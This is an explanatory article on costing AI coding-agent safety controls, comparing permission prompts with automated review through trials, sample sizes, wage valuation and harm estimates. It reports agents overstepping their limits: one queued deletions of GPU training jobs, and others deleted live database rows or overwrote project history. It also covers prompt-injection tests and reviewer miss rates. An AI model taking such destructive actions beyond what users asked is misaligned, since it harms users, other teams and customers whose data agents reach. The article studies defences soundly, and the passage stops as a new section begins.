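Comparing people who chose a tool or control with people who didn't is the weakest of these designs, but it is often the only one available. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) shows how much work it takes to make such a comparison credible. It studies tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft, which was rolling out two coding agents, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, in early 2026.

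Engineers who adopted the tools already differed from those who didn't. Those who had been creating at least two pull requests a week had 34% higher odds of trying Copilot CLI than those who had created none. The odds were 216% higher for engineers if more than a quarter of the colleagues under the same manager's manager had recently used it. A simple comparison of adopters and non-adopters would therefore attribute to the tools work that busier people would have done anyway.

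To deal with this, the researchers built a synthetic control, an estimate of what adopters would have done without the tools:

1. They selected active engineers who used either tool in the week of January 5.
2. They randomly divided a sample of active engineers who had never used either tool into ten groups and calculated each group's average daily number of merged pull requests, meaning those accepted into the main code.
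3. They fitted a model that predicted the adopters' daily average from these ten series, using 461 days of data from before the rollout.
4. They used the model to predict the adopters' output for the next 115 days and compared it with their actual output.

Adopters merged 24.0% more pull requests than the model predicted (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%). Running the same analysis as if the rollout had happened in October 2025 gave −1.1% (−10.6% to 8.6%), consistent with the zero effect a sound method should find when nothing has happened. The gain was 29.4% in February and 20.0% in March and April, but the difference could be due to chance.

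The method accounts for anything that affects adopters and non-adopters alike, such as holidays, but not for events that affect only adopters. If some engineers tried the tools because they had a big project starting in January, the model would count the project's pull requests as a gain from the tools, and the October test wouldn't reveal the mistake. The tools could also affect non-adopters, for example if they spent more time reviewing adopters' code and had less time to write their own. The researchers acknowledge that the number of merged pull requests is a poor measure of quality and that counting them rewards small, frequent changes. They also disclose that they work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

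They also compared each engineer's weeks with one another. Engineers merged 50.1% more pull requests in weeks when they used the tools on five or more days than in weeks when they didn't use them. The researchers treat this as an association, because people may use the tools more in weeks with easier tasks. A similar analysis of prompts could be badly misleading, because developers probably get the most prompts in weeks when their agents do the most work. Prompts would then appear to increase output.

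Pull requests can also increase much more than finished software does. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each AI adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who appeared not to use AI in the same year might have been using it privately. Agents that work alongside the developer increased pull requests by 65% but releases by only 20%. The researchers attribute the gap to later stages, such as review, that still depend on people.

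### What "25% more PRs" could mean

When Anthropic made automated review the default in August 2026, it wrote that among business customers who had adopted it, "auto mode users ship about 25% more PRs." It gave no method, sample size, period or confidence interval, and didn't make clear whether it was comparing these users with colleagues who kept the prompts or with the same people before they switched.

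Even if automated review caused the whole increase, prompts would reduce output by 20%, because going from 125 pull requests to 100 is a loss of one-fifth. For that 20% to be the friction cost of prompts relative to automated review, all of the following would have to be true:

1. The comparison group was actually working with prompts. Many users are not, since Anthropic says that a quarter of interactive sessions start with them off.
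2. Both groups would have shipped the same number of pull requests under the same control.
3. Nothing else that affects output differed between the groups, such as the model they used.
4. A pull request contained as much useful work in one group as in the other.
5. The extra pull requests didn't take time from reviewers. Wu and colleagues recommend that studies of agents count supervision effort as well as output for much the same reason.

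If the first condition fails, the 25% could be too low, because people who had already switched off the prompts had little to gain. If the other conditions fail, it could easily be too high. For example, the people who adopted automated review may have been more experienced users who would have shipped more anyway. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic data showing that new users let Claude Code run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

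If the comparison is between the same people before and after they switched, general improvement could also explain the difference. In a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic estimated that the value of a typical task rose by about 25% in the seven months to April 2026. The matching percentages are a coincidence, since this one measures the value of tasks and not the number of pull requests. But the rise shows how quickly people's use of the tool was changing.

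A loss of 20%, or eight hours of a 40-hour week, is possible for some developers. Someone with 40 prompts a week would have to lose 12 minutes to each, which is hard to believe for prompts answered at a desk. At 100 prompts a day, the loss per prompt would be just under a minute, which is plausible once waiting and recovery are included. Prompts can also stop an agent from working overnight. Anthropic describes a customer, Nuro, whose research agents run overnight under automated review and return finished pull requests by morning. That output counts toward the friction cost of prompts relative to automated review, but a sandbox might also have made it possible.

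Anthropic's own rollout offered a better comparison. From August 14, new sessions on Team plans started with automated review unless someone had set a different default, while Enterprise customers still had to choose it. An analyst could compare the change in pull requests over the next few weeks among all developers on Team plans with the change among all those on Enterprise plans. Including everyone, whether or not they used automated review, would remove most of the self-selection. Some differences would remain, because a week earlier Anthropic had stopped charging Team users for the reviewing model's extra computing, which could have encouraged them to use the agent more.

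That opportunity has largely passed. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, terminal and VS Code sessions now start in automated review in recent versions of Claude Code. Most people who still see a prompt for every risky action in those versions chose that setting, or their employer did. A comparison made today would therefore also have a selection effect from people opting out of automated review.

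### When removing a control is unsafe

A trial with a no-control arm can endanger people who never agreed to take part, such as customers whose data an agent can reach. Comparing two acceptable controls often avoids this problem. In Yan's experiment, each of the three groups had some check on the assistant. An employer could similarly compare prompts against a sandbox, or one prompt per action against one for every ten actions. This measures the difference in friction cost between the two controls rather than the total for either, but the difference is all an employer needs to choose between them.

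A control that isn't in place yet is easier to test, because introducing it in stages takes no protection away from anyone. The employer still has to justify making some teams wait. The wait is reasonable if the employer couldn't have equipped everyone at once, but not if a serious attack is already under way.

If the employer needs the total, it can run the no-control arm on disposable machines with no real data or passwords, though the tasks will then be less typical. Researchers can also simulate the danger. When Anthropic ran a test with planted dangerous commands, it changed only the text of the approval prompt, so approving it never ran anything dangerous.

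### How many tasks a trial needs

A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power with a 5% significance test, which means that a control with no effect would appear to have one in 5% of trials. When the trial randomizes tasks, the number it needs is roughly:

> tasks per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Task times vary widely, so analysts usually work with their logarithms. A small difference in logarithms is about the same as a percentage change, so 0.1 is roughly 10%. Suppose the standard deviation of log task time is 0.8, so a task one standard deviation above the middle takes 2.2 times as long as a typical one. For a 10% change, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 × (0.8 ÷ 0.1)², or about 1,000 tasks per arm.

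| Change in task time | Extra time in a 40-hour week | Tasks needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 hours | About 1,000 |
| 5% | 2 hours | About 4,000 |
| 2% | 48 minutes | About 25,000 |
| 1.25% | 30 minutes | About 64,000 |

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of tasks needed. METR had roughly 400 tasks in each arm. An employer that wants to detect the 30-minute loss from the earlier plan would need about 160 times as many per arm.

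Adjusting for developers' forecasts somewhat reduces the number of tasks needed. If the logarithms of forecast and actual times have a correlation of 0.6, the adjustment removes 36% of the variance (0.6 squared), and the number falls from 1,000 to 640 per arm. Randomizing people rather than tasks increases the number, because tasks done by the same person tend to be alike. If each person does 20 tasks and differences between people account for 10% of the variance, the number rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, from 1,000 to 2,900 tasks (145 people) per arm.

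When the friction cost is small, measuring the lost time directly takes fewer people. If the minutes that developers lose to prompts each week have a standard deviation of 60, the same formula gives 2 × 7.84 × (60 ÷ 30)², so about 63 people per arm could detect a 30-minute difference in one week. The number is so much smaller because the minutes lost to prompts don't include the variation from everything else that makes one task take longer than another. But direct measurement leaves out blocked work, so the employer has to estimate that separately.

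Small trials are likely to miss slowdowns that matter. If a control slows work by 2% and a company tests it with 1,000 tasks per arm, the trial has only about a 9% chance of showing a statistically significant difference. Yet across 1,000 developers working 40 hours a week, a 2% slowdown wastes 800 hours every week.

A finding of "no significant slowdown" therefore doesn't show that the control causes no slowdown. Even if the trial with 1,000 tasks per arm found no difference, the confidence interval would run from about −7% to +7%. The control could be taking up nearly three hours of each developer's week, or saving them almost as much.

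## Turning hours into money and weighing them against protection

Most estimates of friction cost are expressed in money. The analyst multiplies the time each person loses by the number of people and an hourly wage. In the earlier example, permission prompts took a total of 110 hours a week from 100 developers and their administrators. At $75 an hour, that is $8,250 a week, or about $430,000 a year.

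The total can change a lot while the time estimate stays the same. An analyst who includes payroll taxes, pensions and office space might use $110 an hour and get about $630,000. One who keeps the $75 but counts only 46 working weeks gets about $380,000. Removing the prompts also wouldn't cut the company's spending by any of these amounts, because it would still pay the same salaries. The company gains only if developers do something useful with the time saved.

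### When an hour is worth the wage

Transport economists have studied this problem for decades, because governments justify many roads and railways by the time they save. Mackie, Jara-Diaz and Fowkes, in *The Value of Travel Time Savings in Evaluation*, put time savings at around 80% of the monetized benefits of major road schemes in the UK. For business trips, most countries value a saved hour at the wage plus the employer's other labor costs. Dekker, Batley and colleagues (2025), in *Updating the Value of Travel Time*, list the assumptions behind this method, which include the following:

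- The wage equals the value of what an extra hour of work produces.
- Every extra minute of work is productive, however short.
- People put all the time they save into work and none into leisure.
- They would otherwise have got nothing done in that time.
- They neither enjoy nor dislike the time they lose.

All of these can fail for permission prompts. A developer who stays until a task is finished may make up the lost time in the evening, giving up an hour at home at no cost to the employer. A control that infuriates people may cost more than the wages for the time it takes up if it drives someone to quit.

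In a UK study from 2014–15, employees' answers to a survey about business trips implied that an hour saved was worth £18.23 on average, compared with £28.27 by the wage method. The survey value was £5.39 for trips under five miles and £28.62 for trips of at least 100 miles. These values don't transfer to prompts, partly because people can work on a train, but they are a good reason to try several hourly rates instead of assuming that an hour is worth the wage.

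Dekker and colleagues also describe a formula that allows for work done during the lost time:

> value of a saved hour = (1 − p × q) × value of an hour's normal output

Here p is the share of the saved time that the person would have spent working anyway, and q is how productive that work would have been compared with normal. If developers work on something else for half of their waiting time, and are 80% as productive as usual, an hour of waiting costs $45 instead of $75. The cost formula for controls already leaves out waiting time that people put to other use, so an analyst who follows it should keep the full rate to avoid subtracting the same time twice.

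### Herley's 0.98 seconds

Knowing what a control costs doesn't show how much it is worth paying for it. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, proposed that a security rule should take no more time from all users than the attack it guards against takes from its victims. If an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim spends 10 hours clearing up, the rule should take no more than an average of six minutes per user per year.

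> average loss = 1% × 10 hours = 6 minutes per user per year
>
> daily limit = 360 seconds ÷ 365 = just under one second per user

Herley gives the limit as 0.98 seconds a day. A rule that took two seconds a day would waste time overall even if it stopped every attack. For a rule that stopped only half of them, the limit would fall to 0.49 seconds.

Herley concluded that much security advice fails this test, and that people who ignore it are behaving rationally. If users spent even a minute a day reading web addresses to avoid fraudulent sites, that time would be worth about a hundred times the total losses from such fraud. Some advice does less harm than the attacks it is meant to prevent only because so few people follow it.

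An employer can also start with the hours spent on prompts and work out how much harm they must prevent. Prompts that take an hour a week from each of 100 developers take about 5,000 hours a year. To pass Herley's test, they have to prevent at least 5,000 hours' worth of harm a year, such as 500 accidents that each take ten hours to repair, or a single accident that takes 5,000. The people who run the company's systems may be able to judge whether that is plausible even if nobody knows the exact probability of an accident.

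### Whether scattered seconds add up

Herley's test adds up tiny amounts of time from many people. The paper does the same with a spam campaign that brought in $2,731 of sales. If 1% of its 350 million messages reached an inbox and each took 2 seconds to deal with, recipients lost 1,944 hours, worth $28,188 at twice the US minimum wage. But it is hard to name anything a recipient would have done with those 2 seconds.

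Road planners have the same problem when a new junction saves each driver half a minute. *Size and sign of time savings* (Bates and Whelan, 2001) lists the main objections to counting such savings in full. Small amounts of time are less useful than large ones, travelers may not notice them, and a small measurement error could mean that the scheme benefits nobody. The last objection also applies to log data. If a login appears to take two seconds longer under a new control, the estimated total across 100,000 logins is about 56 hours, but if the timestamps could be off by two seconds, the true total could be anywhere from zero to about 111 hours.

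Survey evidence seems to support the objectors. Oxera's *Savings in travel time* (2010), by the economist Chris Riley, describes a reanalysis of British survey data in which people valued each minute much less when the saving was under about ten minutes, and placed almost no value on savings under five. Riley nevertheless argues for counting small savings in full, for two reasons.

First, if a ten-minute saving is worth 50p, or 5p a minute, and the first five minutes are worth nothing, then the next five must be worth 10p each. It is hard to see why those minutes would be worth more than any others. Second, several small road schemes would count for nothing while one large scheme that saved the same total time would count for a lot, even though travelers would end up equally well off.

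Riley's second argument applies directly to AI controls. An employer that ignores the time lost to any control that takes under a minute a day could introduce 30 of them, and its staff would lose up to half an hour a day.

Counting a short delay at its full length can give the right average loss even if people can't use short stretches of time. Suppose a developer can use the time before a meeting only in ten-minute blocks. A 30-second prompt usually takes up leftover time that was too short to use anyway, so the developer loses nothing. But about one time in 20, it leaves too little time for another block, and the developer loses all ten minutes. The average loss is 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5 minutes, the length of the prompt.

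Researchers still disagree about how to value small time savings. Riley acknowledges the awkward question of why a government should count savings that the beneficiaries consider worthless. Bates and Whelan found it hard to reach a conclusion about small savings, and Dekker and colleagues report that a recent Dutch study found that the value of saved time didn't depend on the size of the saving. Daly, Tsang and Rohr (2014), in *The value of small time savings for non-business travel*, see a strong case for going back to data on what people actually do, because surveys about hypothetical trips handle small savings badly. For an AI safety control, the equivalent is to compare finished work with and without it, although a trial needs a very large number of tasks to detect a loss of a few minutes a day.

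In the meantime, Riley advises counting small savings but also reporting how many people gain and by how much. A loss of 500 hours a week could be 3 minutes for each of 10,000 employees or 5 hours for each of 100. In the second case, the employer could probably recover much of the time by helping those 100 people.

### Large harms and harms to other people

In Herley's example, every harm is the same size. Suppose that each year one user in 100,000 also causes a disaster that takes 100,000 hours to fix. The average loss rises from 6 minutes per user per year to 66, and the daily limit rises from about 1 second to about 11. A company with 10,000 users would have a 90% chance of avoiding such a disaster in a given year, so a limit based on its own incident records would usually be the lower one.

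Anthropic describes a near miss of this kind among its own staff. During a long session, an agent queued deletions that would have ended AI training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs, but automated review stopped them. An employer that had averaged the losses from its earlier accidents, most of them perhaps an overwritten file or a lost afternoon, would have had no loss near that size in its data.

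The possibility of a disaster can justify almost any control if nobody has to say how likely the disaster is. An analyst who includes a disaster in the comparison should state its probability, its size and the chance that the control would stop it. For example, a prompt that people approve without reading gives little protection against a disaster of any size.

The harm may also fall on someone who never used the tool. Herley divides the burden of online fraud by who bears it. Banks usually refund stolen money, victims spend time sorting out the case, and everyone else spends effort following advice. A customer may therefore be sensible to ignore the advice, even though the bank bears the loss. When a developer approves a coding agent's prompt that they should have denied, the person harmed may be a customer whose records leak. A limit based only on harm to developers would be too low, so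 the employer should include harm to customers even where it wouldn't have to pay for it.

### How 17% became €31 billion

When an analyst scales up a control's cost from one person or system to a whole company or economy, the result depends heavily on how many people or systems the control affects. A dispute over the European Union's AI Act shows how much such estimates can differ. Mueller (2021), in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, estimated that the act, then a proposal, would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. Mueller worked for the Center for Data Innovation, part of a US think tank that Tech Monitor describes as pro-industry.

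The estimate drew on a study by the research institute CEPS and two partners for the European Commission, in which complying with the act added as much as 17% to the cost of an AI system. The researchers replied to Mueller in CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). They believed that Mueller had multiplied the 17% by the highest estimate of total AI investment from 2021 to 2025, and they objected for two reasons.

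First, the main requirements applied only to high-risk systems, such as those that assess students or decide who gets into a school. The study assumed that these made up 10% of AI systems, and the Commission expected between 5% and 15%. Second, the full 17% applied only to companies that did not already meet any of the requirements. A company that already tests its system for accuracy would face no new cost for doing so.

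The table shows how the total changes with these two assumptions. It assumes that any given share of AI systems accounts for the same share of spending, and the "half" in the last column is only an illustration.

| Share of AI spending that is high-risk | Total if companies meet no requirements already | Total if they already meet half, by cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | €31 billion | €15.5 billion |
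| 35% | €10.9 billion | €5.4 billion |
| 15% | €4.7 billion | €2.3 billion |
| 10% | €3.1 billion | €1.6 billion |
| 5% | €1.6 billion | €0.8 billion |

Mueller defended the estimate and, in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), agreed that the debate depends on what fraction of AI systems the law treats as high-risk. Mueller told Tech Monitor that the Commission's 10% was arbitrary and that up to 35% of the European economy was exposed. The Commission answered that a listed sector could include AI systems that were not high-risk. CEPS accepts that researchers could reasonably challenge the 10%, but even Mueller's 35% gives about €11 billion, roughly a third of the published total.

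The two sides also argued about the baseline. The Commission pointed out that companies have to make their systems accurate and robust anyway to sell them. Mueller replied that if this were true, it would undermine the need for the law. That is a fair challenge to anyone who leaves existing good practice out of the cost but still counts its benefits. Both figures should include only the changes made by companies that would have done less without the law.

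A figure for small companies had a similar weakness. In the press release *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Mueller wrote that a small business would face costs of up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. CEPS suspected that this figure was the top of its own range for setting up a quality management system (€193,000 to €330,000) plus a year's upkeep (€71,400). Only a company with no such system would pay the full set-up cost, and even that company would pay less for its next product.

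The law has changed since then. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) explains that the final 2024 version added rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. A 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The requirements behind most of the €31 billion therefore never applied during the five years the estimate covered, although some companies will have spent money preparing for them.

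The delay doesn't remove the cost. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendment mostly bought time and that its simplifications are more cosmetic than real. Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), head of the industry group DIGITALEUROPE, still uses the old total in the headline of *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, but the article's text puts the cost of complying with the act at €3.3 billion a year, which over five years comes to about half that total.

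A company can make the same mistake with a prompt. Suppose heavy users of a coding agent lose an hour a week to it, and an analyst multiplies this by all 10,000 employees to get 10,000 hours. If only 800 employees use the agent that heavily and the rest don't use it, the total is 800 hours. If those 800 would have spent half of that time checking commands anyway, the prompt adds only 400 hours, a twenty-fifth of the first figure. Converting the 10,000 hours into dollars, as Aikido did with its estimate of time spent on alerts, would make the total more striking but no more accurate.

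### How many dangerous actions a control stops

To decide whether any of these costs is worth paying, an employer needs an estimate of the harm that the control prevents:

> harm prevented = number of dangerous actions × share the control stops × average harm from each

Most tests measure only the share. Anthropic published the largest comparison of people and automated review when it made automated review the default in Claude Code. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behavior it measured. Once in each session, the text of a permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

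The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Automated review blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers stopped only 6 that automated review allowed, and 110 got past both. Adding these testers to automated review would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943, or by about half a percentage point of all commands. For an employer considering whether to keep prompts on top of automated review, that increase is more useful than the 13.6%.

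People also stopped fewer dangerous commands as the session went on, about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the rate for automated review stayed the same. If fatigue caused the decline, showing fewer prompts could both save time and increase protection. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If people who clicked quickly were more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt, some of the decline would reflect their habits rather than fatigue.

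The testers probably did worse in this setting than they would at work. They were using an environment built for the study, with none of their own code at risk, and most developers surveyed by Salerno and colleagues said they grant permission more readily in an isolated environment. In Yan's experiment, people who reviewed every action stopped 59.6% of the overreach, but overreach made up seven of their 18 prompts, so they had more reason to stay alert. How many dangerous actions people catch depends heavily on how rare those actions are and how many prompts surround them.

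Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it sells the automated reviewer and was about to switch millions of sessions to it. A vendor recorded the approvals, which leaves less room for error, but Anthropic still decided what to compare. A test that contains only dangerous commands also can't detect a reviewer that blocks too much, because blocking everything would score 100%. Overblocking doesn't explain the result if the reviewer's false-block rate was anywhere near the 0.4% that Anthropic measured on its own staff's work, and the gap of 75 percentage points is too large for these weaknesses to explain entirely. The test is good evidence that automated review beats people who click through prompts, but it is a poor guide to how automated review compares with a careful engineer who knows the system.

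### Real sessions and real mistakes

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review.

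These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often harm occurs in ordinary use. If there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 with manual approval and 3,000 with automated review, the same percentages would mean 63 harmful sessions with manual approval and 72 with automated review, reversing the comparison. Anthropic doesn't report the number of sessions or the share it flagged. Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because they were working on live systems, where an accident does more damage.

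The least favorable figure for automated review is its 17% miss rate in Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real actions that had overstepped what users wanted. That is about nine misses, and with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The test included only actions that an employee had denied or someone had later flagged, so it left out harmful actions that nobody noticed. Automated review might do better or worse on those.

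In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewing model identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented to it. For example, it treated a request to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic writes that the miss rate is a substantial improvement for people who had turned prompts off and "arguably a regression" for people who carefully check every action. It advises users to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

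The miss rate also differs from one set of cases to another:

| Cases | Share that automated review missed |
|---|---|
| 1,053 planted dangerous commands | 11% |
| 52 real actions that overstepped what the user wanted | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders | 5.7% |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company, after Anthropic had improved the reviewer | 7% |

A writer could make the system look better or worse by choosing to quote the 5.7% or the 17%. The 17% is the most relevant figure for an employer worried mainly about overeager agents, because it comes from real cases. Anthropic warns against treating the 7% as a rate for ordinary use.

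Protection has to be measured against a baseline, just as friction does. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether hidden instructions in web pages and other material could lead agents to do harm. With automated review, none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models in the test. Without it, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was already only 0.09%, or about one in 1,100, so nearly all of the protection in that test came from the models themselves. Even if the attempts were independent, zero successes in 720 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%, so the test can't show that automated review added anything.

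### Hours and harm side by side

A single ratio of benefit to cost can hide the uncertainty in both estimates. If a control takes between 50 and 150 hours a month and prevents between 30 and 600 hours of harm, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.2 to 12. Dividing the midpoints gives about 3, which looks like a clear success even though the control may take more time than it saves.

A ratio also depends on how the analyst classifies the hours. If a control takes 100 hours and prevents 150 hours of harm, its ratio is 1.5. If the analyst subtracts 50 of the prevented hours from the cost instead of counting them as a benefit, the ratio becomes 100 ÷ 50, or 2, although the net gain is still 50 hours. Choosing by ratio can also lead to the wrong control. A control that takes 10 hours and prevents 30 has a ratio of 3, higher than the first control's ratio under either method, but its net gain is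 only 20 hours.

Reporting the two sides separately, with ranges, avoids these problems. The hours in the table below are invented for a company with 100 developers. The range for people runs from the late-session result in Anthropic's test to the result in Yan's experiment. The range for automated review runs from the lower end of the confidence interval for the 52 real cases to the result for artificial data leaks.

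| | Permission prompts | Automated review |
|---|---|---|
| Time lost per week | 80–140 hours | 20–50 hours |
| Who loses it | Developers | Developers, and administrators who list trusted systems |
| Dangerous actions stopped | 5–60% | 70–94% |
| Who suffers when one gets through | Developers, other teams, customers | Developers, other teams, customers |

If these ranges were right for the company, it wouldn't need to put a price on time or harm, because automated review takes less time and stops more. It would need to do so when the control that protects better also takes longer. For example, a team that runs a payment system might have two engineers check every command and stop 98% of the dangerous ones. The company would then have to decide how many engineers' hours to use to stop the extra 4 to 28 dangerous actions in every 100, which depends on what one such action could do to its customers.

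Converting hours into money can also hide who gains and who loses. If a new rule saves an engineer on $100 an hour 60 minutes a week but takes 90 minutes from a support worker on $25, the conversion shows a gain of $62.50, although together they lose half an hour. Mackie and colleagues raise a related problem with travel time, which is that the people who first save the time may not keep the benefit, because it can pass into wages, prices or profits. If a company removes its prompts and then raises its delivery targets to match, the developers are no better off. The company gets the extra output, and the customers whose data the agents can reach carry whatever risk the prompts had been preventing.

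## A worked example of one control costed several ways

Consider an invented company with 400 developers who use a coding agent. Each developer gets 30 permission prompts per working day and works 220 days a year. According to the logs, the median prompt takes 4 seconds to answer and the mean is 9 seconds. The company values an hour of a developer's time at $90, so every minute a day that each developer loses comes to $132,000 a year:

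> 400 developers × 220 days × 1 minute ÷ 60 × $90 = $132,000

These inputs are realistic. Anthropic writes that prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. In Yan's experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, group averages ranged from about 8 to 12 seconds per prompt, though the participants weren't developers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* gives median US pay of $64.44 an hour in 2025. Wages made up 70% of private employers' labor costs in June 2026, according to the bureau's *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026), so an hour of work costs the employer about $92 ($64.44 divided by 0.7).

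### From $264,000 to $3.3 million

The company also surveyed its developers, and 90 of the 400 replied. It first asked them to describe their most annoying prompt, then asked how much productive time prompts "cost" them each day. The average answer was 25 minutes.

| Method | Minutes per developer per day | Hours per year | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median handling time | 2 | 2,933 | $264,000 |
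| Mean handling time | 4.5 | 6,600 | $594,000 |
| Survey | 25 | 36,667 | $3,300,000 |

The median gives the wrong total because it does not reflect how long the slow prompts take. The faster half of the prompts take at most 4 seconds each, so they contribute at most 2 of the 9 seconds in the mean. The slower half therefore accounts for at least 78% of the time.

Comparing two controls by their medians can also exaggerate the difference between them. Thompson and Barber (2000), in *How should cost data in pragmatic randomised trials be analysed?*, describe a trial of two operations for heavy menstrual bleeding. The median costs were £523 and £1,053, a gap of £530, but the means were £790 and £1,110, a gap of £320.

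The survey's 25 minutes equals 50 seconds per prompt, but the logs record only 9. Waiting, recovery and lost work could make up the other 41 seconds, but answers to a leading question are poor evidence that they do. The people who replied may also lose more time than those who didn't. If the 310 who didn't reply lost only the 4.5 minutes a day in the logs, the average across all 400 would be about 9 minutes a day, or $1.2 million a year.

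The popular figure of 23 minutes to recover from an interruption can't apply to every prompt, because thirty prompts would then take 11.5 hours of an eight-hour day. The annual cost would be $91 million, while all of the developers' working time is worth only $63 million. The figure comes from Gloria Mark's interview with Gallup and includes other work people did before returning to a task. An estimate can pass this check and still be wrong. Two minutes per prompt, for example, would add up to an hour a day, which is possible but has no better evidence behind it.

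### A trial with 6,000 tasks per arm

To include waiting and recovery, the company runs a randomized trial with 12,000 tasks, 30 from each developer. Half the tasks have prompts, and all run on disposable machines with no real data. The tasks with prompts take 1.5% more time in total, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.5% to +4.5%. Since 1.5% of an eight-hour day is 7.2 minutes, the best estimate is a cost of about $950,000 a year. The interval runs from a saving of $950,000 to a cost of $2.85 million.

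A prompt can save time, even though it takes time to answer. A developer who reads it may notice that the agent has misunderstood the task and stop the agent before it wastes an hour.

The trial rules out the survey's figure of 25 minutes, or 5.2% of the day, but it doesn't rule out zero. It also can't distinguish between the two totals from the logs, 0.4% and 0.9% of the day. With the task times assumed in the earlier sample-size calculation, the company would need about 45,000 tasks per arm to detect a 1.5% slowdown reliably.

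Even the conclusion about the survey depends on treating the 12,000 tasks as independent, which they aren't, because each developer did 30 of them. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* (Nugent and Kleinman, 2021) gives an approximate correction for this. If the company had assigned each developer to one arm for the whole trial, and the correlation between the same developer's tasks were only 0.02, the interval would be √(1 + 29 × 0.02), or about 1.26, times as wide. It would run from −2.3% to +5.3%, so the trial would no longer rule out the survey's 5.2%.

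Randomizing tasks instead avoids much of this widening, but not the uncertainty that arises if prompts slow some developers more than others. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) simulated studies in which a tool's effect varied between workers. The 95% intervals that treated tasks as independent contained the true effect only 88% of the time with 16 workers and 89% with 60. The company therefore still needs to group the results by developer, even with 400 developers.

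The result also depends on which average the analyst uses. Lijo reanalyzed METR's first trial and got a 19% slowdown when averaging the logarithms of task times, as METR had, but 24% when comparing total hours. Much of the gap probably arose because times varied more when AI was allowed, and a logarithmic average gives long tasks less weight than they have in the total.

A small difference in spread could double the invented company's estimate. Suppose its 1.5% had come from comparing average logarithms of hours, and the logarithms were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.82 with prompts and 0.80 without. Total hours would then be about 3.2% higher with prompts, and the annual cost would be about $2 million.

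The choice of significance test can also change the conclusion. Thompson and Barber describe a back-pain trial in which the average patient cost £360 under one treatment and £508 under the other. A test of the means gave a p-value of 0.32, far above the usual cutoff of 0.05. A test based on ranks gave 0.02, but that test doesn't compare total costs.

### If the alternative is automated review

The company's alternative to prompts is automated review, not running agents without any check. Each developer's agent takes about 200 actions a day that would need review. At the 0.4% false-block rate Anthropic measured on its own staff's work, each developer would have 0.8 false blocks a day. The company assumes each false block takes a minute of the developer's time on average.

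> 0.8 minutes a day × $132,000 = $105,600 a year
>
> $594,000 − $105,600 = $488,400

By the mean-time method, prompts therefore cost $488,400 a year more than automated review. The two would cost the same if each false block took about 5.6 minutes instead of one, or if setting up and maintaining automated review took another 5,400 hours a year. The company should check the one-minute figure before switching, because it hasn't timed any false blocks, and its trial has no data on them because neither arm used automated review.

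A large ratio can make this difference sound bigger than it is. Anthropic reports that with automated review, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. If the invented company's interruptions fell by the same factor, each developer would get about 3 prompts a day instead of 30. At 9 seconds per prompt, that would save each developer 4 minutes a day, less than 1% of their working time.

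The company also needs to compare the time spent on prompts with the damage they prevent. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is for a dangerous command, which makes 264 a year. In Anthropic's test, people stopped 13.6% of such commands. At that rate, they would stop about 36 a year, at roughly $16,500 each. Compared with no control, the prompts would be worth the time only if the average dangerous command did at least that much damage. At the 60% rate from Yan's experiment, the break-even point falls to $3,750.

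Lijo recommends reporting this kind of break-even point, so that readers can apply their own view of how much harm an error does.

### Three reports from the same figures

A delivery manager who wants the prompts removed could write the following report without making an arithmetic mistake. The notes in italics mark the slanted choices.

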